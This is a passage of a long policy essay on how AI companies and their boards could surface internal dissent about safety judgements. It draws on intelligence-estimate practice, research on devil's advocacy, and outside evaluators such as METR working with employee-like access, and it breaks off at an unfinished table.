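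OpenAI gives a different account. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised them for moving quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Altman has said that Toner's recollection of events is wrong. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot weigh the two accounts against the evidence.

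If WilmerHale is right, this dispute was mostly not about what OpenAI's models could do. It still matters here because a board that relies on management for one settled judgement must be able to trust management's account of how it was settled. According to the directors, they were told that a safety panel had given approvals it had not given, and they found out about a skipped approval by luck.

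The case also supports one part of the first view. Supporters of that view want the other side to see a complaint and have to answer it, which never happened with the memo. If the directors had put the allegations to Altman and checked them with the people involved, they would have been better able to explain themselves to the staff. Sutskever answered that Altman would have used the warning to stop the process. A rule that everyone must argue inside the company before going to the board does not help much when the complaint is about the person who runs the argument.

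OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee can now demand reports, but it would still need some reason to ask whether anyone had skipped a step. Anthropic's rule is better in this respect because the board gets the internal feedback without asking for it. However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deliver that feedback. The scaling policy guarantees that staff can report misconduct by the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member, but it has no matching guarantee for complaints about the chief executive.

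## The view that dissent should be printed beside the official judgement

Supporters of the second view want an objection printed in the same document as the conclusion it disputes, so that nobody has to decide whether to pass the objection on. Their model is the National Intelligence Estimate, in which US intelligence agencies have had the right to record their objections since 1950.

### How an estimate takes shape

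Senior civilian and military officials usually request an estimate, and leaders in Congress can do so too, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside specialists under the Director of National Intelligence, runs the process. One of its officers first writes terms of reference, which define the questions, and sends them to the agencies for comment, so they can object to a question before anyone has answered it. METR made this kind of objection when it complained that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, but it could do so only after Anthropic had finished its report.

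One or more analysts then write a draft, which the agencies negotiate line by line in a stage called coordination. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 briefing for members of Congress, notes that this can take a long time. The final draft goes to the National Intelligence Board, a group of senior agency representatives chaired by the Director. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, once the board approves the estimate, it goes to whoever requested it, the president, senior policymakers and relevant members of Congress.

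The conclusions are officially the Director's. Agency heads can try to change the Director's mind but cannot outvote the Director. An agency that fails to persuade the Director can state its own view in the document. Dissents once went into footnotes, and officials still call them footnotes, although newer estimates often include them in the main text.

The legal right to dissent is limited. Under the National Security Act, an estimate must include the agencies' alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", so the body that runs the drafting decides whether to include them. In practice, an agency relies on custom and on the standing of its head, who can complain to the Director in person. The right belongs only to agencies, so a CIA analyst who disagrees with the CIA's position cannot add a dissenting footnote.

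A right to dissent also does little for readers when agencies don't take part in the assessments or the reports don't arrive. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council in 2025, during a conflict with the Director's office, and has resumed on some of them only in recent months. In the meantime, decision-makers received fewer reports that combined the agencies' views. Lawmakers also briefly stopped receiving reports from the Director's office in June 2025 and again in January 2026.

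### The rules since 2004

After the agencies' faulty 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces today's standards for analysts to that law. Marchio, a former official who helped to write the standards, argues in the 2026 history *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* that the agencies had tried many of the same reforms in the 1970s, let them lapse and had to rediscover them.

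The Act's provisions on analytic integrity are now in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. The Director must make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence, and that person may not help produce any of it. He or she regularly reviews a sample of reports and should check whether the analysts expressed their uncertainty properly, separated evidence from assumptions and, where appropriate, included alternative analyses. The Director must also name an official whom analysts can approach about bias or poor reasoning.

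Congress changed these provisions in December 2025. The new law requires an annual survey of intelligence staff about the objectivity of analysis, though the Director's office was already surveying thousands of analysts and managers about this. It also ended the Director's annual briefings to Congress on the quality reviews. Congress must still receive a yearly report on analysts' complaints that lists the products they complained about, but that requirement expires in December 2027.

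The detailed rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.) When analysts express a probability in words, they must use one of two sets of terms, and each term has a fixed range:

| Range | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
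| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The "unlikely" in Anthropic's survey covered the first three of these ranges and half of the fourth.

Analysts must also distinguish the probability of an event from their confidence in the judgement, which reflects how good they think the evidence and reasoning behind it are. An analyst might put the chance of a coup at 10% but have little confidence in that figure because the sources are poor. Analysts who state a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as the probability, because readers tend to confuse the two. If a company says only that "the risk is very low", readers can't tell whether it has strong evidence of safety or has merely failed to find evidence of danger.

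Several other rules bear on disagreement:

- Authors should state any assumption that their argument depends on, and explain what would follow if it were wrong.
- They should assess plausible alternative explanations and identify signs that would make each one more or less likely.
- They should explain how a judgement differs from the last one published on the subject.
- They should bring "significant differences in analytic judgment" to readers' attention, for example when two agencies disagree.

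Under the third rule, Anthropic would have had to explain in November how the judgement had changed from "not yet by a factor of 2" to a finding that it had met the threshold.

The analytic ombuds at ODNI hears analysts' complaints. The ombuds reports to a deputy director but has no other job in the office, and keeps complaints confidential unless they involve serious misconduct or the law requires disclosure. Analysts at other agencies must try their own agency's procedures first, unless they think those would expose them. Analysts can complain that a report is biased, whereas Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy does not clearly allow such complaints. The ombuds can counsel, arbitrate, make recommendations or open an inquiry, but ODNI does not give the ombuds power to have an analyst's dissent printed.

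ODNI made technical amendments to the directive in 2022 and 2023, and it was still the governing standard in August 2026. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would write the directive's main rules into law. The committee writes in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) that the relevant section "codifies" the directive. The section would also strengthen the directive by stating that analysts "shall", rather than "should", bring significant differences to readers' attention. Most products of 300 words or more would also need a section explaining how their authors had handled sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and differences of view.

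The standards may not make estimates more accurate. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces more accurate judgements. Any of these could be wrong. Even then, an overseer could learn from a printed dissent where the authors were unsure.

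### The case for printing dissent

The main argument for printing dissent is that it shows readers where experts disagree and why. A director who learns that two of five reviewers think a model has crossed a threshold knows that the decision was close. If the dissent shows that the two accept all the test results but read the threshold differently, the director also knows that more testing will not help and that the board should clarify the rule. If it shows that they distrust a particular test, the board can order a better one. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about estimates, which at a minimum require analysts to confront and describe their differences.

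Printing dissent also gives the majority a strong reason to answer it. Under the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI apply to releases, nobody has to answer an internal critic. But if the critic's argument will appear a few lines below the conclusion, readers will notice if the majority hasn't answered it. The majority may also find that it can't answer the argument and change the conclusion. No dissent would then appear, so a report without dissent might mean either that everyone agreed from the start or that the critics persuaded the majority.

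Printing dissent also has a more modest benefit, which is that authors do not have to find wording everyone can accept. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, which gave no precise probability of catastrophe, could have included two figures and the reason for the difference between them.

### Objections

The intelligence agencies' process does not always work that way. John McLaughlin, who was in charge of estimates as deputy director of central intelligence, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation watered judgements down. In principle this should not happen, because an agency that dislikes a sentence can dissent from it, and the Director needs nobody's consent. But when the drafters want a united document, an agency can threaten to dissent unless they change a "will" to a "may". If they agree, the reader gets neither the firm judgement nor the dissent. A company could reduce this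 problem by having reviewers write down their own estimates before negotiations start and printing those estimates however the text changes.

A second objection is that agencies dissent in their own interests. An air force that wants more bombers has a reason to overestimate how many the enemy has. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that agency perspectives can shape conclusions, particularly when a judgement about a threat affects the size and make-up of US forces. Marchio also describes how tight budgets after the Second World War contributed to disagreement and turf wars between agencies. Teams inside companies have similar interests. A safety team may get more staff if a model looks dangerous, and a product team may get to release the model if it does not. But these interests also affect the official judgement, and leaving out the dissent does not remove them. Naming the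 team that dissents at least lets readers allow for its interests, as readers of intelligence estimates can when they see which agency objected.

Dissents can also become too numerous to weigh. A board member with 20 footnotes and an hour to read them may give up and go back to the conclusion. A company could therefore limit the first page to dissents that would change the official judgement or the decision, merge those that make the same point, and put objections to details in an appendix. Someone who did not write the official judgement should decide which dissents qualify.

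Readers may cite whichever view suits them, regardless of which side most of the experts took. The Congressional Research Service reports concern about this "cherry picking" if Congress held hearings on estimates. Publication makes the problem worse because the public gets a summary. In December 2007 the Director released the main judgements of an estimate on Iran. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and "moderate-to-high confidence" that it was at least keeping open the option to develop such weapons. The release came during diplomatic efforts, and many people thought it was a mistake. A legislator could have quoted either judgement alone. Secrecy would avoid this, but the public would have to trust the official conclusion without knowing that anyone doubted it. For AI companies, a better remedy is to keep the dissent next to the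 conclusion in every version, including the press release.

The hardest objection to answer is that an estimate can only record disagreements that already exist. Senior intelligence officials who reviewed the work on Iraq in 2004 found that analysts usually drafted estimates from their own earlier work, with little outside opinion. If all the analysts rely on the same mistaken assumption, none of them will dissent from it. An AI company whose researchers all use the same benchmarks and talk to each other every day could easily have this problem, and a right to dissent would not fix it.

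### Proposals for AI companies

People who discuss AI safety online have proposed several ways for companies to show how opinions differ among their staff. Companies could run anonymous surveys about safety and publish the results. They could encourage executives, employees and board members to write regularly and openly about safety and governance, including their disagreements over important policies. Each company could also keep a page on how likely it thinks various catastrophes are, where it would acknowledge that views inside the company vary before giving the leadership's figures.

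A survey covers people who would never post under their own names, but it shows only how far apart their answers are. Open writing supplies reasons, though only from those who feel secure enough to write, and a reader cannot tell how many colleagues agree with them. The page of probabilities would give the leadership's view and little of anyone else's. None of the three is tied to a particular decision. An estimate is more useful to a board in that respect, because both it and the dissent address the same defined question. A survey about whether a named model has crossed a named threshold would come closer to an estimate than one about safety in general.

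Critics of these proposals worry that a company that published a 10% chance of catastrophe might lose customers and attract regulators, while a rival that said nothing would avoid both. Others reply that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk at around 25% without obvious harm to the business. That is some evidence, but he gave the figure in an interview, and lawyers and investors would read an official company document more closely. Companies could publish at the same time so that none of them stood out, although competition law might complicate such an agreement.

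### Who would hold the right to dissent

An AI company has no separate agencies, so in this respect it is more like the CIA than the whole intelligence community. A company that copies the estimate must therefore make a decision that the intelligence agencies have never had to make.

Giving every employee the right to a printed dissent would be the most generous option, but it would produce the longest documents, and many of the dissenters would not have seen the evidence. Giving that right to team heads would be closest to the agency model. Team heads have some standing in the company and can filter out weak objections, but they can also block a strong one from a junior researcher. An outside reviewer such as METR does not depend on the chief executive for promotion, but it joins late, sees what the company shows it, and gives its own view rather than the staff's.

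The right to dissent should probably belong to a small panel, named before anyone drafts the judgement, whose members see all the evidence. Existing groups could do this, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which has already written one published review. Each member should be able to dissent alone, since requiring a majority of the panel would keep minority views out of the report. Members should write their own dissents. The company could redact secrets from them on the same grounds as in the rest of the report, but it should not be able to hide that someone dissented or which conclusion they rejected.

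The panel would still need protection from the people it criticises. OpenAI's leadership, for example, could decline to reappoint a dissenting member of its group when the one-year term ended. A board could approve appointments and removals itself. The National Security Act lets those in charge of the drafting decide when a dissent is "appropriate", and the board should avoid that weakness.

Staff outside the panel could answer a survey. The company would print the full range of their answers and let them give reasons anonymously. In a survey of only 16 people, colleagues might guess who wrote what, so the company should survey more people or send the reasons to the panel first.

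### The survey result as an estimate

The following illustration shows what would change if dissent were printed beside the official judgement. It is not an Anthropic document, and it uses only Anthropic's survey of 16 employees and publicly known facts about the company's tests. The dissenting reviewer is imaginary, and the reasons given are not those of any of the five employees who chose a higher answer.

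> Claude Opus 4.6 probably could not become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. The chance is below 50%, but the survey cannot support a narrower range because its form did not distinguish 1% from 49%. Confidence in this judgement is low, because only 16 people took part and the form's wording suggested which answer the company expected. Eleven chose the lowest answer. The organisers wrote only to the other five. Afterwards, none of the five maintained that the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. The judgement also assumes that researchers can tell whether a model could do a colleague's job. If they can't, the survey is weak evidence in either direction. One member of the review panel disagrees and puts the chance at roughly even, arguing that the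 model passes most of the company's tests of autonomy, so those tests no longer show the limits of its ability, and that modest changes to the scaffolding might catch many of its remaining mistakes. To decide between the two views, the company could improve the scaffolding and give the model a sample of projects that new researchers completed in their first months. The minority view would gain support if the model finished most of them without correction, and lose support if it kept making the same mistakes. The company could then ask all 16 people again, this time for percentages.

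A full estimate would also have included Anthropic's other evidence about the model's weaknesses, which might well have justified a lower probability and more confidence.

Even so, the short version is more useful to a board than the statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. The directors could order the test with the sample projects, or ask why the organisers had not written to the other 11.

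## The view that someone should be appointed to argue the other side

Supporters of the third view want an AI company to appoint someone to argue against its conclusions, because a right to dissent has no effect if nobody uses it. The people who doubt the company's official judgement may be few, junior or worried about their jobs, and sometimes there are none.

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where from 1587 an official with that title argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the reported miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, to argue against her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) because the Church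 had replaced a critic who was playing a part with one who believed what he was arguing, and much of the evidence about appointed opponents concerns that difference.

### Forms of appointed opposition

A devil's advocate is one person who argues against a conclusion, whether or not they believe the objection. The role takes few resources, but the advocate usually starts from the official draft and may accept its framing.

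Here, a "red team" is a standing group whose job is to challenge accepted judgements, though the term also covers people who attack computer systems to find their weaknesses. The CIA set up its Red Cell within days of the September 11, 2001 attacks. According to Marchio, the Red Cell's papers were "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment", so it could raise a possibility without having to show that an existing estimate was wrong.

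A rival team gets the same evidence as the official authors and reaches its own judgement. The best-known example is Team B, which in 1976 reviewed US estimates of Soviet forces. A rival team can notice that the official authors asked the wrong question, but it needs several skilled people for weeks or months.

US intelligence agencies considered a permanent devil's advocate after they failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. His deputy Daniel Graham had a staff member play the part at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974. Graham also suggested writing an artificial dissent for estimates that passed unanimously year after year, and printing it, labeled as artificial, in an annex.

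Most of the managers Colby's staff then interviewed disliked the idea. Some thought the role would push people towards extreme positions, because everyone would know they were playing a part. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a view the agencies had no basis for holding. The staff study also observed that managers were happiest with the versions least likely to have a real effect. A compromise proposed in February 1975 would have limited devil's advocates to papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or very costly to get wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

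### Experiments that compared an appointed critic with none

While the agencies argued about practicality, management researchers were testing the idea on small groups, mostly through two techniques. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a plan without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, someone reverses the plan's assumptions to build a complete counter-plan, and the group debates both plans.

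David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking in a 1986 laboratory study, in which groups of business students worked on a strategy case. Both techniques led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was the best at bringing out sound assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more accepting of their group's decisions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner repeated the comparison with middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989). The groups using either technique again made better decisions than the consensus groups but accepted them less readily.

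In a 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments to date, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy worked better than the "expert" approach, in which decision-makers simply receive a recommendation. Results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent. The comparison with the expert approach is probably the most relevant one for an AI company, because a board that receives a risk report with no criticism attached is in a similar position.

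By 2019 there were 52 studies of such techniques. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, found that experiments favoured devil's advocacy while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, and the field studies used practising managers. Fjermestad also noted that the experiments left out leadership. This is a serious gap, because students criticising a case study do not have to worry about displeasing a chief executive.

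### Experiments that compared an appointed critic with a sincere one

Nemeth suspected that people respond differently to a critic who is playing a part. In her first experiment, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and everyone started out favouring less than $150,000 on a scale that ran to over $525,000. The researchers scripted the messages each participant saw. In some groups one member argued for a high award as her own opinion, while in others the same member made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

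Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held, even though the technique is meant to make people question their position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether the advocate's real opinion mattered. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. Some participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, some knew that she disagreed with her own arguments, and some knew that she believed them. None of these versions led participants to suggest significantly more or better solutions, but a sincere dissenter using the same words did. The comparison with the advocate who believed her arguments is striking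 because she differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to take the role. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage less with someone they know is acting, partly because they can't hope to change an actor's mind.

Nemeth and her colleagues counted thoughts and solutions but did not measure whether a group reached the right answer. Participants also read messages on a screen and never argued with anyone face to face.

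Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). They asked groups of three students to choose one of four pilots for an airline. One candidate was clearly the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the information so that each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for every rival, so a group could find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew. The researchers then formed groups according to which candidate each member preferred before the discussion.

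| Preferences before discussion | Groups | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

So a dissenter who was wrong still helped. Groups with a disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups without one, and brought up 71% of the available information instead of 54%. It made almost no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. But the gain from 7% to 26% was barely statistically significant, and the researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random because so few students preferred the best candidate at the start.

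The disagreement in that study was real, so the study does not show what an appointed critic would have achieved. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared the two directly in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Putting people who really disagreed in the same group did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate did. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) had already reported that devil's advocacy reduced this bias, but by less than real disagreement did.

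That conclusion is more favorable to the technique than Nemeth's, and some later work is more favorable still. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) used a problem with divided information, like the one about the pilots, and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which the researchers thought might make a decision harder to carry out. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008), groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. They were less likely to keep backing a losing option when they had both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

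An appointed critic is therefore probably better than none but worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's work also suggests that a well-meaning company could easily undermine a sincere critic by mistake. If managers name a researcher who is known to doubt a safety argument as the official devil's advocate, her colleagues may start to discount what she says.

Intelligence agencies use these methods but have added little to this evidence. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, studied "structured analytic techniques", a family of formal methods that includes devil's advocacy and rival teams. Its report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), found that none of the agencies interviewed routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. It also reviewed 29 long CIA papers, six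 of which openly used a technique. Those six generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the others, but the study did not test whether their judgements were more accurate.

One of the six presented the work of two competing teams. Artner and colleagues complained that it did not say whether the analysts really disagreed or were only doing an exercise. Readers need to know this because a split among experts is evidence about how uncertain the question is only if the split is real rather than assigned.

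### The estimates before the Abbottabad raid

In spring 2011, US officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Shortly before the raid, a red team of analysts reviewed the CIA team's case and was less sure than the people leading the hunt. President Obama heard separate probabilities from several people. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) reports that these ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and that Obama found the discussion confusing and even misleading.

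Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 60%. He told Obama that he was deliberately estimating low because he remembered how the agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons. Obama concluded that it was a coin flip. In an interview with WUSF (2014), Jeffrey Friedman argued that this conclusion gave the most weight to the lowest estimates, which he considered the least credible. The average of the 40%, 60% and 95% estimates is 65%, well above even odds.

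Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities can always be reduced to one number. Suppose a decision-maker thinks that an analyst who says 40% and one who says 80% are equally likely to have the right figure. The decision-maker should then put the chance at the average, 60%, and treat it like any other 60% if the decision depends only on the present odds. In their view, a statement of confidence is most useful when it shows how far new information might move the number. It may be worth waiting if another month of surveillance could move 60% to 90% or 20%, but waiting achieves little if nothing is likely to move it.

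*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes their account of what Obama meant. It argues that he was recognising that he had to decide without knowing, rather than estimating the odds at 50%. Obama later said he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". The objection has some merit. Someone might give a figure of 40% because they find the evidence thin or because they are correcting for a past failure, and the president could allow for Morell's correction only because Morell told him about it.

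Bin Laden was there, and US forces killed him on May 2. An estimate of 60% is also compatible with that outcome, so it does not show that the person who said 95% was the best judge. The more useful lesson for an AI company's board is that separate estimates are valuable, but each should come with its main reason, and the directors should agree in advance how to combine them. Otherwise they may fall back on 50% whenever the experts disagree.

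### The Rumsfeld Commission

The Abbottabad analysts learned within weeks whether their assessments were right. A rival group that reviewed the missile threat to the United States in 1998 had to wait much longer, and its record is harder to judge.

In 1995 a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that, over the next 15 years, no country other than the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the contiguous 48 states. Republicans in Congress who wanted a national missile defence thought it greatly understated the threat. A panel under Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence, reviewed the estimate in 1996. It criticised the work as rushed, but found no political bias and thought the technical case for the conclusion was stronger than the estimate had made it appear.

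Congress had also ordered a review by a nine-member commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld. Republican leaders had a say over six of the seats and Democratic leaders over three. The members disagreed about missile defence, but in their July 1998 report they unanimously concluded that North Korea and Iran could each build a missile able to do major damage to the United States within about five years of deciding to, and that Washington might not know for years that they had decided. The commission reached this answer largely by changing the assumptions, supposing that these countries would get foreign help, test much less than the superpowers had, and accept inaccurate and unreliable missiles.

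Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised US analysts, and many people took the launch as proof that the commission was right. In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. In their next major estimate, the agencies gave more attention to what other countries could do, rather than what they were likely to do.

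The missiles took longer. North Korea's next long-range rocket failed less than a minute into a 2006 test, and the country first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, 19 years after the report. Iran had not tested one by then. The 1995 estimate's main forecast held up through 2010, the end of the 15 years it covered.

Defenders of the commission can reply that it never predicted a missile by 2003, because the five years began when a government decided to build one, and nobody outside those governments knew when that was. But this makes the judgement almost impossible to refute, since if no missile appeared, it might only mean that nobody had yet decided to build one. The commission was probably right that the official authors had relied too heavily on American and Soviet experience, but it was less useful as a guide to when the danger would arrive.

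An opponent at an AI company could easily make the same kind of claim, such as "this model could automate most research within six months of a serious attempt." The company should ask what result would count against the claim, and by what date.

The two reviews also show how much a review depends on the people who arrange it. The Gates panel and the commission examined much the same problem within two years of each other but left readers with very different impressions, partly because the panel asked whether the forecast was sound and the commission asked what might go wrong.

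### What an AI company could copy

AI companies have already published some examples. The author of the dissent report that OpenAI's training guidelines require is a devil's advocate. The internal reviewers of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report were closer to sincere dissenters, since they wrote what they thought. Given the experiments, a company should look for the second kind of critic before it creates the first. It could do so in this order:

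1. Before any discussion, everyone who will contribute to the judgement writes down a probability that the model has crossed the threshold, with the main reason.
2. If some of them disagree with the likely conclusion, they write the opposing case as their own opinion, and nobody calls them devil's advocates.
3. If nobody disagrees, the company appoints an opponent who has not worked on the model, and the report says that this person was assigned the position.
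4. Either way, the opposing case names the evidence that would settle the matter and a date by which it should be available.

The first step takes little effort and would have made Anthropic's staff survey more informative. For the third, the challenger should be chosen carefully. Richard Shryock, who ran the staff that studied the idea for Colby, thought a good challenger needed a different perspective more than deep knowledge, and should not share the experts' preconceptions or read all the daily reporting. At an AI company, that might be a researcher from an unrelated team or a former employee. But someone with too little technical knowledge would be easy to dismiss, so a pair might work better than one person.

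A full rival team is too expensive to use for every release. The conditions in the 1975 compromise would be a reasonable test of when to use one, and an estimate as close to the threshold as Anthropic's in August 2026 would meet them. The rival team should receive the raw data as well as the draft report, and finish its own estimate before reading the official one.

The harder problem is who should choose the opponent. Executives who want to release a model have a reason to pick a gentle critic, and the managers interviewed in 1974 preferred the weakest versions of the idea even without a product to sell. A legislature or regulator would be more independent of the company, but it may have its own policy to defend, as many supporters of the Rumsfeld Commission did. A board committee seems the best choice for routine cases. It could choose from candidates nominated by both staff and managers,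 and guarantee that the opponent's next promotion does not depend on the people whose work he or she attacked.

The committee should also avoid appointing someone who always argues that the danger is greater. A US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction recommended in 2005 that contrarian groups be "licensed to be troublesome", but criticised Team B for always taking a harder line. An AI company can overestimate or underestimate what its model can do, so if it announces that a model has crossed a threshold, the appointed person should argue that the model has not.

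Companies could give the job to an AI system, which would be cheap, could work continuously and would have no promotion at stake. Marchio suggests that such systems could act as devil's advocates on unlikely events with severe consequences. They could be good at listing objections that people have overlooked. But everyone would know that the system had been told to object, and Nemeth's participants held more firmly to their original views under that condition. If the company used the model under review, or a closely related one, the directors would also be relying on that model to make the case against its own safety.

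## The view that outsiders should question the staff themselves

Supporters of this view want outsiders to question staff without waiting for anyone to object. An outsider who can interview staff and read their internal discussions can ask a researcher who has never dissented what she thinks, then ask her colleagues the same question. The outsider might be an embedded assessor, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, or part of a team that visits for a few weeks. Either could find doubts that nobody had written down.

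### The case for letting outsiders in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals and asked governments to require the same of them. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long document can still be incomplete.

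Timing is another of METR's reasons. It has argued since January 2025 that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only the company is using it. Someone working inside the company can hear about such a model months before it has a system card.

Ajeya Cotra's complaint that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify also supports questioning staff directly. Readers could not verify the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2", but an interviewer could have asked ten researchers for their own figures. METR's recent study of Anthropic, which Cotra calls a "deep-access investigation", is the closest thing so far to a trial of this idea.

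Amodei wants evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess whether models and their training processes are aligned. Evaluators would come across disagreements while doing this work, but finding them is not the proposal's main purpose, and a company could keep the whole commitment without letting anyone publish them.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

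Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. In the United States, federal examiners have long worked on site at the largest banks. They learn about a bank's risks partly by talking to the staff who manage those risks. Supporters of this view want assessors at AI companies to do the same.

METR has much less power than a bank examiner, which weakens the comparison. It is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in, and nobody has to answer its questions. Bank examiners work for the government, and federal law lets them question a bank's officers under oath. Regulators can also order the bank to change what it does.

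METR informs the public better than bank regulators do, because it publishes its conclusions. Bank regulators generally keep their examination findings confidential, so depositors rarely learn what the examiners thought.

Legal power to question staff doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what they say. Supervisors had identified many weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

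### What Anthropic agreed to in October 2026

On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish conclusions about the risk. The aim was to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and "what the company itself understands".

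Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

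METR's published approach to transparency allows it to tell readers when a company has used its redaction rights and whether a finding depends heavily on what the company removed. Without that disclosure, a redacted document would look complete. Readers who know that METR based a conclusion on hidden evidence can give less weight to the visible argument and more to METR's reputation. But METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

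These terms are better than the ones METR had earlier in the year. In its four-company exercise of February and March, METR could test internal models and read their written reasoning. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could go into the public report. The companies had no editorial control, and METR said the process gave it more access and editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. But a company could leave the exercise without METR announcing it, so a reader of the final report could not tell whether a fifth company had joined and dropped out. Anthropic announced the October arrangement, so it would find it harder to end that one quietly.

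| Work by METR in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could keep from readers |
|---|---|---|
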